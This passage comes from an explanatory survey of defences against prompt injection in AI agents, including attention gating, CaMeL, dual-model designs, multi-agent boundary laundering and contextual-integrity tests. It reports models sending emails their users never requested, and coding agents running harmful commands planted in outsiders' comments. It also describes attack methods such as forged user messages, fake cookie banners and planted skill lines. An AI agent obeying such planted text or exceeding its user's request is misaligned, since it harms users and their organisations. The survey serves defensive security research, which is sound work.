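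The alternative is a soft gate, which reduces the influence of untrusted text without removing it. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of increasingly strong reductions. They first reduced attention to all untrusted text equally in every head of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and ran the agent tasks of AgentDojo. The first column below gives the factor by which each setting shrinks an untrusted token's share of attention relative to a trusted token's.

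| Factor for untrusted text | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 53.6% | 23.8% |
| about 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| about 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| about 0.04 | 22.6% | below 0.4% |
| Learned separately for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |

A mild reduction helped the agent finish more tasks, presumably because fewer injections diverted it. At a factor of 0.04, the agent was nearly immune to injections but completed fewer than half as many tasks as with no defence. On AgentDyn, a similar set of tasks in other settings, it completed only 2.7 per cent. Using a single factor for the whole network therefore means trading task completion for security. The gates in the last row largely avoid this trade-off by treating attention heads differently.

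### A gate for each head

An earlier paper, *Attention Tracker* (2024), found that when an injection succeeds, certain heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the planted one. It proposed detecting attacks by averaging these heads' attention to the original instruction.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that this average was hardly better than chance on AgentDojo for most of the model families they tested. The heads had been chosen using simpler data, and long tool outputs disturbed the attention pattern the method relied on. The method also left out heads whose attention shifts towards the user's instruction during an attack. A classifier that weighted every head, whichever way its attention shifted, detected attacks better on several benchmarks but still transferred poorly to AgentDojo when trained on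 other data.

Heads of Security, the defence that Shilov and colleagues developed, leaves the choice of direction to training. It sorts tokens into three channels:

- *Trusted* text comes from the system prompt, the user and the model itself.
- *Untrusted* text usually comes from tools, such as a fetched web page.
- *Template* tokens are the role tags and other fixed markers of the chat format.

For a query at position n in channel c_n, each head computes

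$$\tilde a=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}+\big\{\log\sigma(g_{c_n,c_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{n}\right)$$

where d_h is the length of a key in that head. The number g is learned separately for each head and each pair of channels. The gate σ(g) lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the token's share before normalisation.

Suppose a head gives the same score s to a trusted instruction and an untrusted one, and attends to nothing else. Without gates, each gets a weight of 0.5. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the weights become

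$$\frac{1\cdot e^s}{1\cdot e^s+0.1\cdot e^s}\approx 0.91,\qquad \frac{0.1\cdot e^s}{1\cdot e^s+0.1\cdot e^s}\approx 0.09$$

An attacker can regain the lost attention in two ways. The first is to raise the untrusted instruction's score by ln 10, or about 2.3, which returns the weights to 0.5 each. The second is repetition. Because the gate applies to each token separately, ten untrusted tokens with the original score would together get as much weight as the one trusted token. The attacker needs this to happen in many heads at once, and each head has different gates.

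Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and three channels make nine pairs, so the defence trains 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 gates. SecAlign trains 349 million parameters on the same model. The gate defence freezes the rest of the network, so training can redirect information but cannot add new skills to the model.

Every gate starts at σ(1), or about 0.731. This has no effect at first, because a factor common to all tokens cancels in the softmax. But the heads in GPT-OSS-20B include an attention sink, an extra score that takes weight without supplying any information, so that a head can in effect attend to nothing. If only the text had gates, a sink and a token with equal scores would start with weights of 0.58 and 0.42 instead of 0.5 each. The researchers therefore gave the sink its own gate, bringing that model's total to 18,432.

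The training uses SecAlign's method of teaching the model to prefer one reply to another, on the same kind of data as the omelette example. The whole data block is untrusted, including the word "Omelette". If the gates shut out the block, the model would lose the name of the dish along with the question about yoga, and couldn't produce the preferred recipe. So the training rewards gates that let the model use a document without obeying it, which the ring 3 labels in *Origin Is All You Need* never require.

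A later section compares the finished defence with SecAlign and ASIDE, both of which gave way more easily to attackers who could adapt.

### Heads that turn away and heads that turn towards

To see what the gates had learned, Shilov and colleagues calculated for each head how far they shift the attention of trusted tokens, T, away from untrusted ones, U:

$$\Delta=\log\sigma(g_{T,T})-\log\sigma(g_{T,U})$$

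In the example with gates of 1 and 0.1, Δ is about 2.3. Most heads in both models had a positive Δ, meaning they shifted attention away from untrusted text, while a minority had a negative Δ and shifted attention towards it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the shifts were spread fairly evenly over the layers. In Llama, the largest shifts clustered between layers 15 and 40 and again near the end.

The researchers suspected that the heads that turn attention towards untrusted text help the model notice attacks. They tested this with a task from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, in which an assistant has to summarise emails and raise an alert about anything suspicious. Some emails contain an instruction to send a message. The team switched off the gates on one group of heads at a time in GPT-OSS-20B.

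| Active gates | Followed the injection | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only on heads that turn away | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only on heads that turn towards | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The large difference in detection supports the hypothesis. Gates that increase attention to untrusted text made the model about two and a half times as likely to flag an injection, while the other gates made it about a third as likely. But with all gates active, the defended model flagged fewer attacks than the original.

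SecAlign's training had a similar side effect in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own test. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 89.8 per cent of injections before that training and 54.6 per cent after it, although neither version sent a message. In both defences, the preferred replies answer the user without mentioning the planted instruction, so training rewards the model for ignoring an attack but never for reporting it. A company that relies on these alerts to find out who is attacking it would receive fewer of them.

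The test is too easy to show whether it would be enough to keep only the gates that turn towards untrusted text. In the table, these gates reduced obedience about as much as the others, but even the unprotected model followed fewer than 1 per cent of the injections. The gates also changed how the model represents the source of text internally, which a later section covers.

### Speed and other kinds of attention

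Changing attention can slow a model down. Fast implementations avoid storing the full matrix of attention weights, and Zeng and colleagues report that methods that need this matrix can make text generation up to 2.4 times slower. *Origin Is All You Need* adds its numbers to the mask that a standard fast routine already accepts, so it needs no special code.

Zeng and colleagues instead edit the value vectors, the information that attention collects, and leave the attention weights unchanged. Their method, V-Steer, finds the heads in which a lower-ranked instruction contributes more to the first predicted token than a higher-ranked one. In those heads, it enlarges the values of the higher-ranked instruction and shrinks those of the lower-ranked one. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and the second token's value shrinks to a tenth, their contributions become 0.5 and 0.05. A gate that reduced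 the second token's weight by the same factor would give 0.91 and 0.09, because the softmax shifts the lost weight to the first token.

V-Steer needs no training, and it makes its edits once, before the reply begins. In one set of tests where the system message and the user's message conflicted, it raised the share of Llama 3.1 70B's replies that followed the system message from 4.9 to 92.0 per cent. However, the two conflicting passages have to be identified first. When an application fetches an email, it has no record of whether the email contains an instruction, or where.

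Some newer architectures have no attention weights to adjust. In its basic form, linear attention replaces the softmax with a running sum:

$$o_i=\Big(\sum_{j\le i}v_jk_j^{T}\Big)q_i$$

The matrix in brackets stays the same size however long the text is, so these models need less compute to run on long inputs. But the contributions of the user's request and the email are already mixed in the matrix by the time the model uses it to process a new token. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their gates don't carry over directly to these models, which would need a different mechanism for limiting what untrusted text contributes.

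## Enforcing the boundary outside the model

Training, source marks and attention gates are meant to make a model less likely to follow an outsider's instructions. Many security engineers instead assume that some attacks will always get through, and they design the application so that a successful attack can do little harm. In such a system, the model may still generate a request to send a confidential file to a stranger, but ordinary code controls whether the file is sent.

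### An inherently confusable deputy

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made this case to developers in December 2025, in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it can undermine the precautions people take by leading them to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. Parameterised queries fixed SQL injection by enforcing a distinction that databases already make between instructions and data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. In his view, training the model to prefer real instructions, marking the data and detecting attacks all try to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it.

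That description fits ordinary models better than the modified networks in the last two sections, which include a token's source in their computation. But those networks still followed some injected instructions, so a developer using one would still have to plan for failure.

David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy. A programmer can fix the compiler that overwrote the bills by making it check whether the customer may write to that file. But nobody knows how to build an equally reliable check into a language model, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can make the confusion rarer and less harmful. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

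The agency therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker who gets text into the prompt can use every tool the model can, and to limit those tools with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. Marking outside text, for example with XML tags, makes attacks harder. Blocking known phrases achieves little, because attackers can keep rewording an attack. Developers should also log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries, and failed calls may reveal the attack before it works. Buyers should distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection altogether.

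David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier gives an older example. In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T payphone could call for free, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it couldn't fix the general problem while commands and voices travelled on the same line. In the 1980s, a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel, so callers could no longer get free calls by playing a tone.

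Schneier sees no way to do the same inside today's language models, because much of their value comes from letting data change what they do. Somebody may find a way, but until then he expects piecemeal defences, including ordinary access controls on what the model can do.

### Privileges that drop with the reading

The agency's article also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Once an assistant has read a stranger's email, it should no longer be able to search the user's mailbox or send mail from it, because the stranger can't.

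If a prompt contains text from several parties, and P_k is the set of things party k may do, the rule leaves the model with only what all of them may do:

$$P_{\mathrm{model}}=\bigcap_k P_k$$

The restriction has to last as long as the untrusted text stays in the prompt, and it has to apply again whenever the prompt includes notes the model made from that text. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot could not have read the company's confidential files while the attacker's email was in its prompt.

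It also could not have answered an honest supplier's question from those files. Applying the rule to a single model removes much of what people want an assistant for. The designs below therefore divide the work between models with different privileges, much as the telephone engineers divided it between channels.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the basic version. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, an ordinary program, carries out their requests and keeps the outside text away from the privileged model. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

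1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under the name VAR1. It tells the privileged model the name but does not show it the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

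An instruction in the email can still take over the quarantined model, but that model can only produce text, and the text never enters the privileged model's prompt. An exception is safe when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it on.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also doesn't stop a user from pasting hostile text into a request. And an attacker can still try to use a summary to trick the user into copying private data to the attacker's website.

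### One request through CaMeL

Another gap in the two-model pattern is that it protects the choice of tools but not the values passed to them, as a team at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out in 2025. If the quarantined model looks up the address for an email, an attacker can make it return a different address, and the privileged model will use that address without seeing it.

The team's own system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where every value came from. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model, here called the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and passes untrusted text to the quarantined model.

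Suppose the user writes: "Send Bob the document he asks for in his latest email, at the address he gives there." The planner might produce this:

```
email    = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
name     = quarantined_model("Which document does this ask for?", email)
address  = quarantined_model("Which address does this give?", email)
document = find_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
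```

The interpreter attaches tags to each value, which CaMeL calls capabilities. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe them, they record a value's sources and who may read it. When a program computes a value v from inputs u_1, u_2 and so on, the cautious way to combine the tags is

$$\mathrm{sources}(v)=\bigcup_k \mathrm{sources}(u_k),\qquad \mathrm{readers}(v)=\bigcap_k \mathrm{readers}(u_k)$$

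The new value inherits the sources of all its inputs, and only people allowed to read every input can read it. In the example, Bob's email is a source of both the name and the address. It is also a source of the document, because the email determined which file the program fetched.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call. A policy for sending email might require that the user already trusts the recipient and that the recipient is allowed to read the attachment. If Bob gives his usual work address, the message goes out, but if he gives a new private address, the interpreter can ask the user for approval.

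Now suppose an attacker has added text to Bob's email, perhaps in a passage that Bob forwarded. The attacker can try several things:

- *Adding a step*, such as deleting files, fails because the planner finished the program before anyone read the email.
- *Changing the address* works on the quarantined model, but the policy then blocks the message or asks the user about it.
- *Changing the document* may succeed. If the quarantined model names the salary list and Bob may read it, Bob receives the salary list.
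- *Spoiling the answer* makes the request fail.

If the program also had the quarantined model write a covering note, the attacker could control the note's text, and Bob would receive it from a colleague he trusts.

Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that doesn't add more AI to the problem. He argues that a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks fails as security because attackers will look for the remaining one per cent. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) thought CaMeL looked like an important advance.

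The CaMeL paper does not claim to have solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and update the policies. If they are too strict, the system keeps asking for approval, and users learn to approve everything. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

### Where the tracking can fail

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally models the two-model pattern, and in that model an injection cannot add a tool call. The paper also shows that tagging data with its sources is not enough for every plan. Suppose a program sends one file if an email is urgent and another if it isn't. The email determines which file is sent, but neither file is tagged with the email as a source because neither was computed from it. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap by also tagging values that depend on such a choice.

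Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that some information still escapes. Their example adapts a problem that computer scientists have known for decades. In outline, it runs as follows:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(...)
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the interpreter tags `tmp` as secret and skips the line that would change `rich`. It tags only the assignments it runs, so `rich` stays true and untagged, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email is sent. Anyone who receives the email therefore learns that the balance is above the threshold, although the interpreter never detected a secret value reaching the email.

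An email's sender cannot make CaMeL's planner write these lines, so the gap matters only if a plan happens to include them. But Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL reruns failed programs in a loop that it doesn't track. Whether a policy blocked a program can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal the rest. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that blocks such flows, and proved its guarantees in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs. The guarantees don't cover what a program can reveal by failing to finish. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

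### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, and later tests support that claim on security. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on the whole benchmark, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, the paper's own defence, completed 59. With an attack present, CaMeL completed 195 of 629 tasks and SecureClaw completed 356.

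Other tests also showed a large loss of utility. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policies halved its utility on the banking tasks. All three papers present rival systems, and an adapted version of CaMeL may perform worse than one tuned by its developers.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) also measured a substantial loss. The team, which includes Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, gave five models industrial maintenance tasks that several agents have to share. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The team used no policies, so these figures cover only the loss from planning in advance.

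Part of the loss occurs because the planner writes a program for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format by reading the output, but CaMeL's planner needs to know the format beforehand, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to every tool's description. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the planner committed to a plan too early. Sometimes a result showed that the task needed another step, and the program had no way to add one.

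Planning in advance also has an advantage, because software can check the plan before it runs. CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, converts the program into a map of its possible runs and tests it against rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send message}\Rightarrow\text{recipient trusted}\big)$$

where **AG** means "at every step of every possible run". If a plan breaks the rule, the checker returns a run that shows how, and the planner can use it to repair the program. CaMeL alone would discover the problem only when it reached the forbidden call, perhaps after an hour of other work. The map simplifies loops, so the checker also rejects some safe plans.

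### Six patterns for narrower agents

A company that needs an agent for one job can often use a simpler design than CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular applications and designing them so that untrusted text they have read cannot trigger harmful actions. Their six patterns include the two designs above.

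| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | What goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
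| Two models | A model without tools reads outside text for one with tools | The values it returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The earlier step, such as a database query |

Map-reduce shows how giving a model a narrow task can limit an attack. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Malicious instructions in a file can cause it to be included by mistake, but the attacker could have achieved that by making the file look like an invoice.

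The patterns take away little of an email assistant's usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the choice and order of its actions should very rarely depend on what an email says, so the assistant could plan them first and still do most of its work. An injection could still alter a reply, for instance by hiding private data in characters that don't appear on the screen. Asking the user to approve each message would catch many attacks, but even a careful user would miss hidden characters. Reviewing messages is also much harder through a voice interface than on a desktop.

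A coding agent loses more of its usefulness under these restrictions. Asking for approval gives weak protection because a hijacked agent can add a line that refers to a malicious package, which the programmer may then install. In the paper's safest design, a quarantined model reduces outside documentation to a strict list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. The agent then never sees the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise combining patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

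### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide a task between agents, and protecting each agent separately is then not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. An orchestrator received the user's request, a second agent could query a database, and a third could send emails and Slack messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent over Slack to a colleague called Julie, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

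The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The third agent's planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted text and the agents can handle a reasonable range of requests. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. One part contains instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering it. The other contains named values that the receiving agent's planner cannot read.

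They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools between agents. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The tests used fixed attacks, none of which worked against GPT-5.5 even without a defence. The differences therefore come mainly from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which 36.1 per cent and 24.6 per cent of undefended attacks succeeded, respectively.

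### When the next step depends on the text

Planning in advance works as long as the user's request determines the steps, but many useful requests don't. A user may ask an assistant to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email, and a planner that cannot read the email cannot plan those tasks. A user may also ask the assistant to fix a program, where the steps depend on the error messages.

CaMeL's defenders reply that fewer tasks are like this than people think. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests that claim on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before each click, and the screen may contain a hostile advertisement. In the paper's version, the planner never sees the screen and writes a program with branches for what it might show. A quarantined model describes the screen, another call checks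 the description against a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the program takes the matching branch.

These plans were far longer than those for AgentDojo, averaging 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7. About half of each plan was a fallback that didn't run. Foerster and colleagues report that the method retained up to 57 per cent of the performance of a leading model. That figure counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded, which was the case for 62 of 109 tasks with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first attempt succeeded on 31. Achieving the higher figure in practice would require a way to pick the best of five plans, which the researchers have not yet built.

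A branching plan also lets an attacker influence which of the planned actions the program takes, though not add new ones. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering. They built an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. The plan included a routine step to find and close such banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Checking the page's underlying code stopped some versions of the attack but not others, and a second model had trouble telling fake banners from real ones. Policies are hard to apply here because a click at a given point on the screen could do anything.

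Fides, another two-model system, hides the contents of tool results from the planner, which chooses one action at a time. In the same tests, Fides did about as well as CaMeL. Because it calls the planner again at every step, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

Other designs still let the agent act, see the result and decide what to do next, but focus on controlling its actions. SecureClaw works this way, which helps explain why it completed twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL. Kairos enforces its rules at the boundary between the agent and the rest of the system. On AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent, and the agent completed 85.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, about as many as it did without the defence.

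*Kairos* reports that attacks succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, compared with 37.8 per cent against an undefended agent. Without an attack, the agent completed 51.7 per cent of the tasks, almost as many as without the defence. Under attack, it completed 37.1 per cent, down from 55.5. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, and a model that detects injections were about as secure, but agents using either one completed fewer than 6 per cent of the tasks under attack.

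Foerster and colleagues concede that two-model systems face a fundamental limit when untrusted text specifies the sequence of actions, as when a colleague emails a list of tasks. An application can still show the list to the user and treat the approved tasks as the user's own request. This keeps the authority with the user, but it brings back the problem of tired users approving everything. It also assumes that an instruction in an email never has authority of its own. Critics dispute this, pointing to emails that contain legitimate approvals.

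## The case against separating by source

A genuine approval in an email is a problem for the defences described so far, because the assistant should act on it even though someone other than its user wrote it. In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used such cases to make a broader objection, which they later extended in a revised paper. They argue that the line between instructions and data is the wrong one to defend, because agents often have to act on what third parties write, and an attacker may need only a false statement, which contains no command for a defence to catch.

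### Instructions worth following

An agent that ignored all instructions in third-party text would fail at ordinary tasks. For example, a checkout page tells customers to log in first, and a software package comes with installation steps. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that earlier benchmarks hid this problem. Third-party text in those benchmarks rarely contains helpful instructions, and only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 new tasks involving shopping, code repositories and daily life, each requiring the agent to use at least one helpful third-party instruction.

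Without a defence or an attack, GPT-4o completed 53.3 per cent of these tasks. With ProtectAI, a classifier that screens tool results for injections, it completed none, and with a similar classifier called PIGuard it completed 10 per cent. CaMeL also completed none, but its result is hard to interpret. Every task requires replanning as well as outside instructions, and CaMeL's fixed program rules out replanning, so it would fail these tasks however it handled outside instructions.

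Meta-SecAlign did much better, completing 55 per cent of the tasks, while 9.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. Its developers trained it to ignore instructions in data, so this result counts against a simple version of the objection. The model can apparently still use a page's directions as information about how to do what the user asked.

Skill files are a harder case because they consist entirely of instructions. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) planted harmful lines in 23 skills and paired them with ordinary tasks, making 202 combinations. Attack success rates reached 80 per cent. Some of the lines would be harmful anywhere, but others depended on the setting, such as one instructing the agent to copy each edited document to a backup server. *Skill-Inject* tested these lines under one operator policy that approved the action and another that prohibited it. Following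 the same line was therefore correct in one test and a breach in the other, and a filter that reads only the skill file could not distinguish the two cases.

Ranking sources gives the right answer when the operator's policy prohibits the backup, because the operator outranks the skill file. An agent that makes the backup anyway has failed to apply the ranking. Source alone leaves the question open only when the operator has no policy on backups.

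### Five questions about a refund

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose judging an agent's actions by contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004 as a theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its context. For example, a doctor may pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe each flow: its sender, its receiver, its subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition that permits the flow.

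Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosures to actions. They treat an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. In their example, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Suppose the assistant's user is a finance officer who has told it to pay approved refunds.

| Parameter | Question for the agent | In the refund email |
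|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The employee who signed it, or somebody using that name |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account in the email |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The employee's, and those of the company that pays |
| Information type | What does the request involve? | A payment of a certain amount for a certain trip |
| Transmission principle | What authority permits it? | The finance officer's instruction, if the head really approved |

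The request is ordinary, since paying refunds is the assistant's job. Whether it should pay this one depends on the last row. The assistant should pay if the head approved the trip, but not if the sender invented the approval, and the email can contain the same words in both cases. A defence that prevents the email from influencing any payment stops the fraud but also leaves the honest employee without a refund.

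The agent has to identify the five values first, and then judge whether the action is legitimate, given the interests of the people affected and the purpose of the setting. An attacker can interfere with the first stage by lying about the approval, or with the second by describing the hardship a delay would cause.

### One clause in 4,200 pairs

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model generate 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair share a body and differ in one clause. In one version, the sender claims that the recipient's assistant already has permission to reply, perhaps under a company policy, while in the neutral version the sender says that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains the stock phrases of prompt injection.

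Two classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had to distinguish emails with the false claim from neutral ones across all 8,400 emails. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email with the false claim than to a randomly chosen neutral one.

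These scores are unsurprising because Meta trained the classifiers to find a different kind of text. Better training on emails could teach them to spot claims of permission, but not to tell which are false, because that depends on what the user has authorised, which they can't determine from the email.

In the next test, each model received a system prompt, a tool for sending email, a user's request and one of the emails. A restrictive user asked only for something like a summary, while a permissive user asked the assistant to reply. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

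| Model | Restrictive user, neutral email | Restrictive user, false claim | Permissive user, neutral email | Permissive user, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian count every email sent for a restrictive user as an error. The false claim raised the error rate by only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign, so nearly all the errors would have happened without it. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that models exceed the user's request than that they fall for false authority.

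The system prompt also told the assistant to send emails directly whenever appropriate, without writing a draft or asking the user, and listed common communication norms among the grounds for deciding. The restrictive user had not prohibited a reply, and the sender of the neutral email had invited one. Some of the replies counted as errors may therefore have been reasonable under those instructions.

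### Why SecAlign sent more

Despite its training, SecAlign sent far more unrequested emails than the original Llama. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training covered only familiar injection patterns, or that it assumed outside text would never call for action, an assumption that conflicts with their system prompt.

The email test also differs in format from SecAlign's training. Chen and colleagues trained on general text tasks, whereas the email test added a tool and a system prompt with conditional permissions. During training, they put untrusted text in a special input role, but it is unclear from the description of the email test which role held the email. If the email was part of the user's message, the model had no signal that it should distrust the text.

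Even putting untrusted text in the correct role may not prevent attacks. Shilov and colleagues followed SecAlign's format when they asked for summaries of emails from LLMail-Inject, a collection of injections written by people. SecAlign still called tools in 29.95 per cent of its replies, often with invented recipients and text. Attacks succeeded in 12.7 per cent of cases, compared with 2.1 per cent for the original Llama. The team concluded from the transcripts that SecAlign treated the system prompt's instructions on how to use tools as encouragement to use them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested SecAlign on emails from that collection, but with a different prompt, and it sent nothing.

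The model's readiness to send email therefore depends heavily on the surrounding prompt, so a mismatch between that prompt and its training is a plausible cause of the unrequested emails. Shilov and colleagues trained their attention gates on the same data, and no attack in their LLMail test succeeded against the gated model, so the goal of separation isn't itself the source of the fault. They think more varied training examples might also reduce the fault in SecAlign. But a mismatch cannot explain why the original Llama, which never had this training, sent about half of the unrequested emails.

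### Forged context

Those emails were fixed, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian next let an attacker revise them. They sampled 150 scenarios in which the user had not asked the assistant to send anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the attacks, and the assistant ran on the same model. For each scenario, the attacker could send three independent series of up to 15 emails, and a judge model explained what had gone wrong after each failure.

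The attacker succeeded in 96.7 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent, or one scenario in 150, for the original emails. Persistence explains only part of the difference, since the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4 per cent of cases. Without further changes, the best emails also worked against GPT-5.4 in 63.3 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6 per cent.

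The most common method was to include a forged earlier message from the user. In the case the paper traces in detail, the assistant had correctly attributed a plain claim of permission to the sender and refused to act on it, but it attributed the forged message to the user.

That mistake is about source, since every word of the forgery arrived in somebody else's email and an application that tracked provenance would have labelled it accordingly. The paper's most striking figure therefore partly supports better separation by source. Critics can answer that a genuine quotation from the user would arrive the same way and get the same label.

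In another version of the attack, the attacker had to persuade the assistant without inventing any permission, such as by stressing the harm of a late reply. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0 per cent of cases against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as only indicative, because the attacker often invented a permission anyway.

False information can also get past defences that stop nearly all planted commands. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, planted text that imitates the structure of the record around it. The model mistakes the attacker's words for a field that the application filled in, such as a comment's author. It continues with the user's task but relies on false information. Against recent agent defences, planted commands succeeded in at most 0.7 per cent of cases,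 while planted data succeeded in up to 50 per cent.

The team also demonstrated the attack on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. An outsider's comment appeared to come from a project's maintainer, and the agent ran the harmful commands in it. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents need to separate trusted data from untrusted data, as well as instructions from data. This would divide text by source more finely, whereas Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian want to judge the whole context.

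### The right sender, the wrong request

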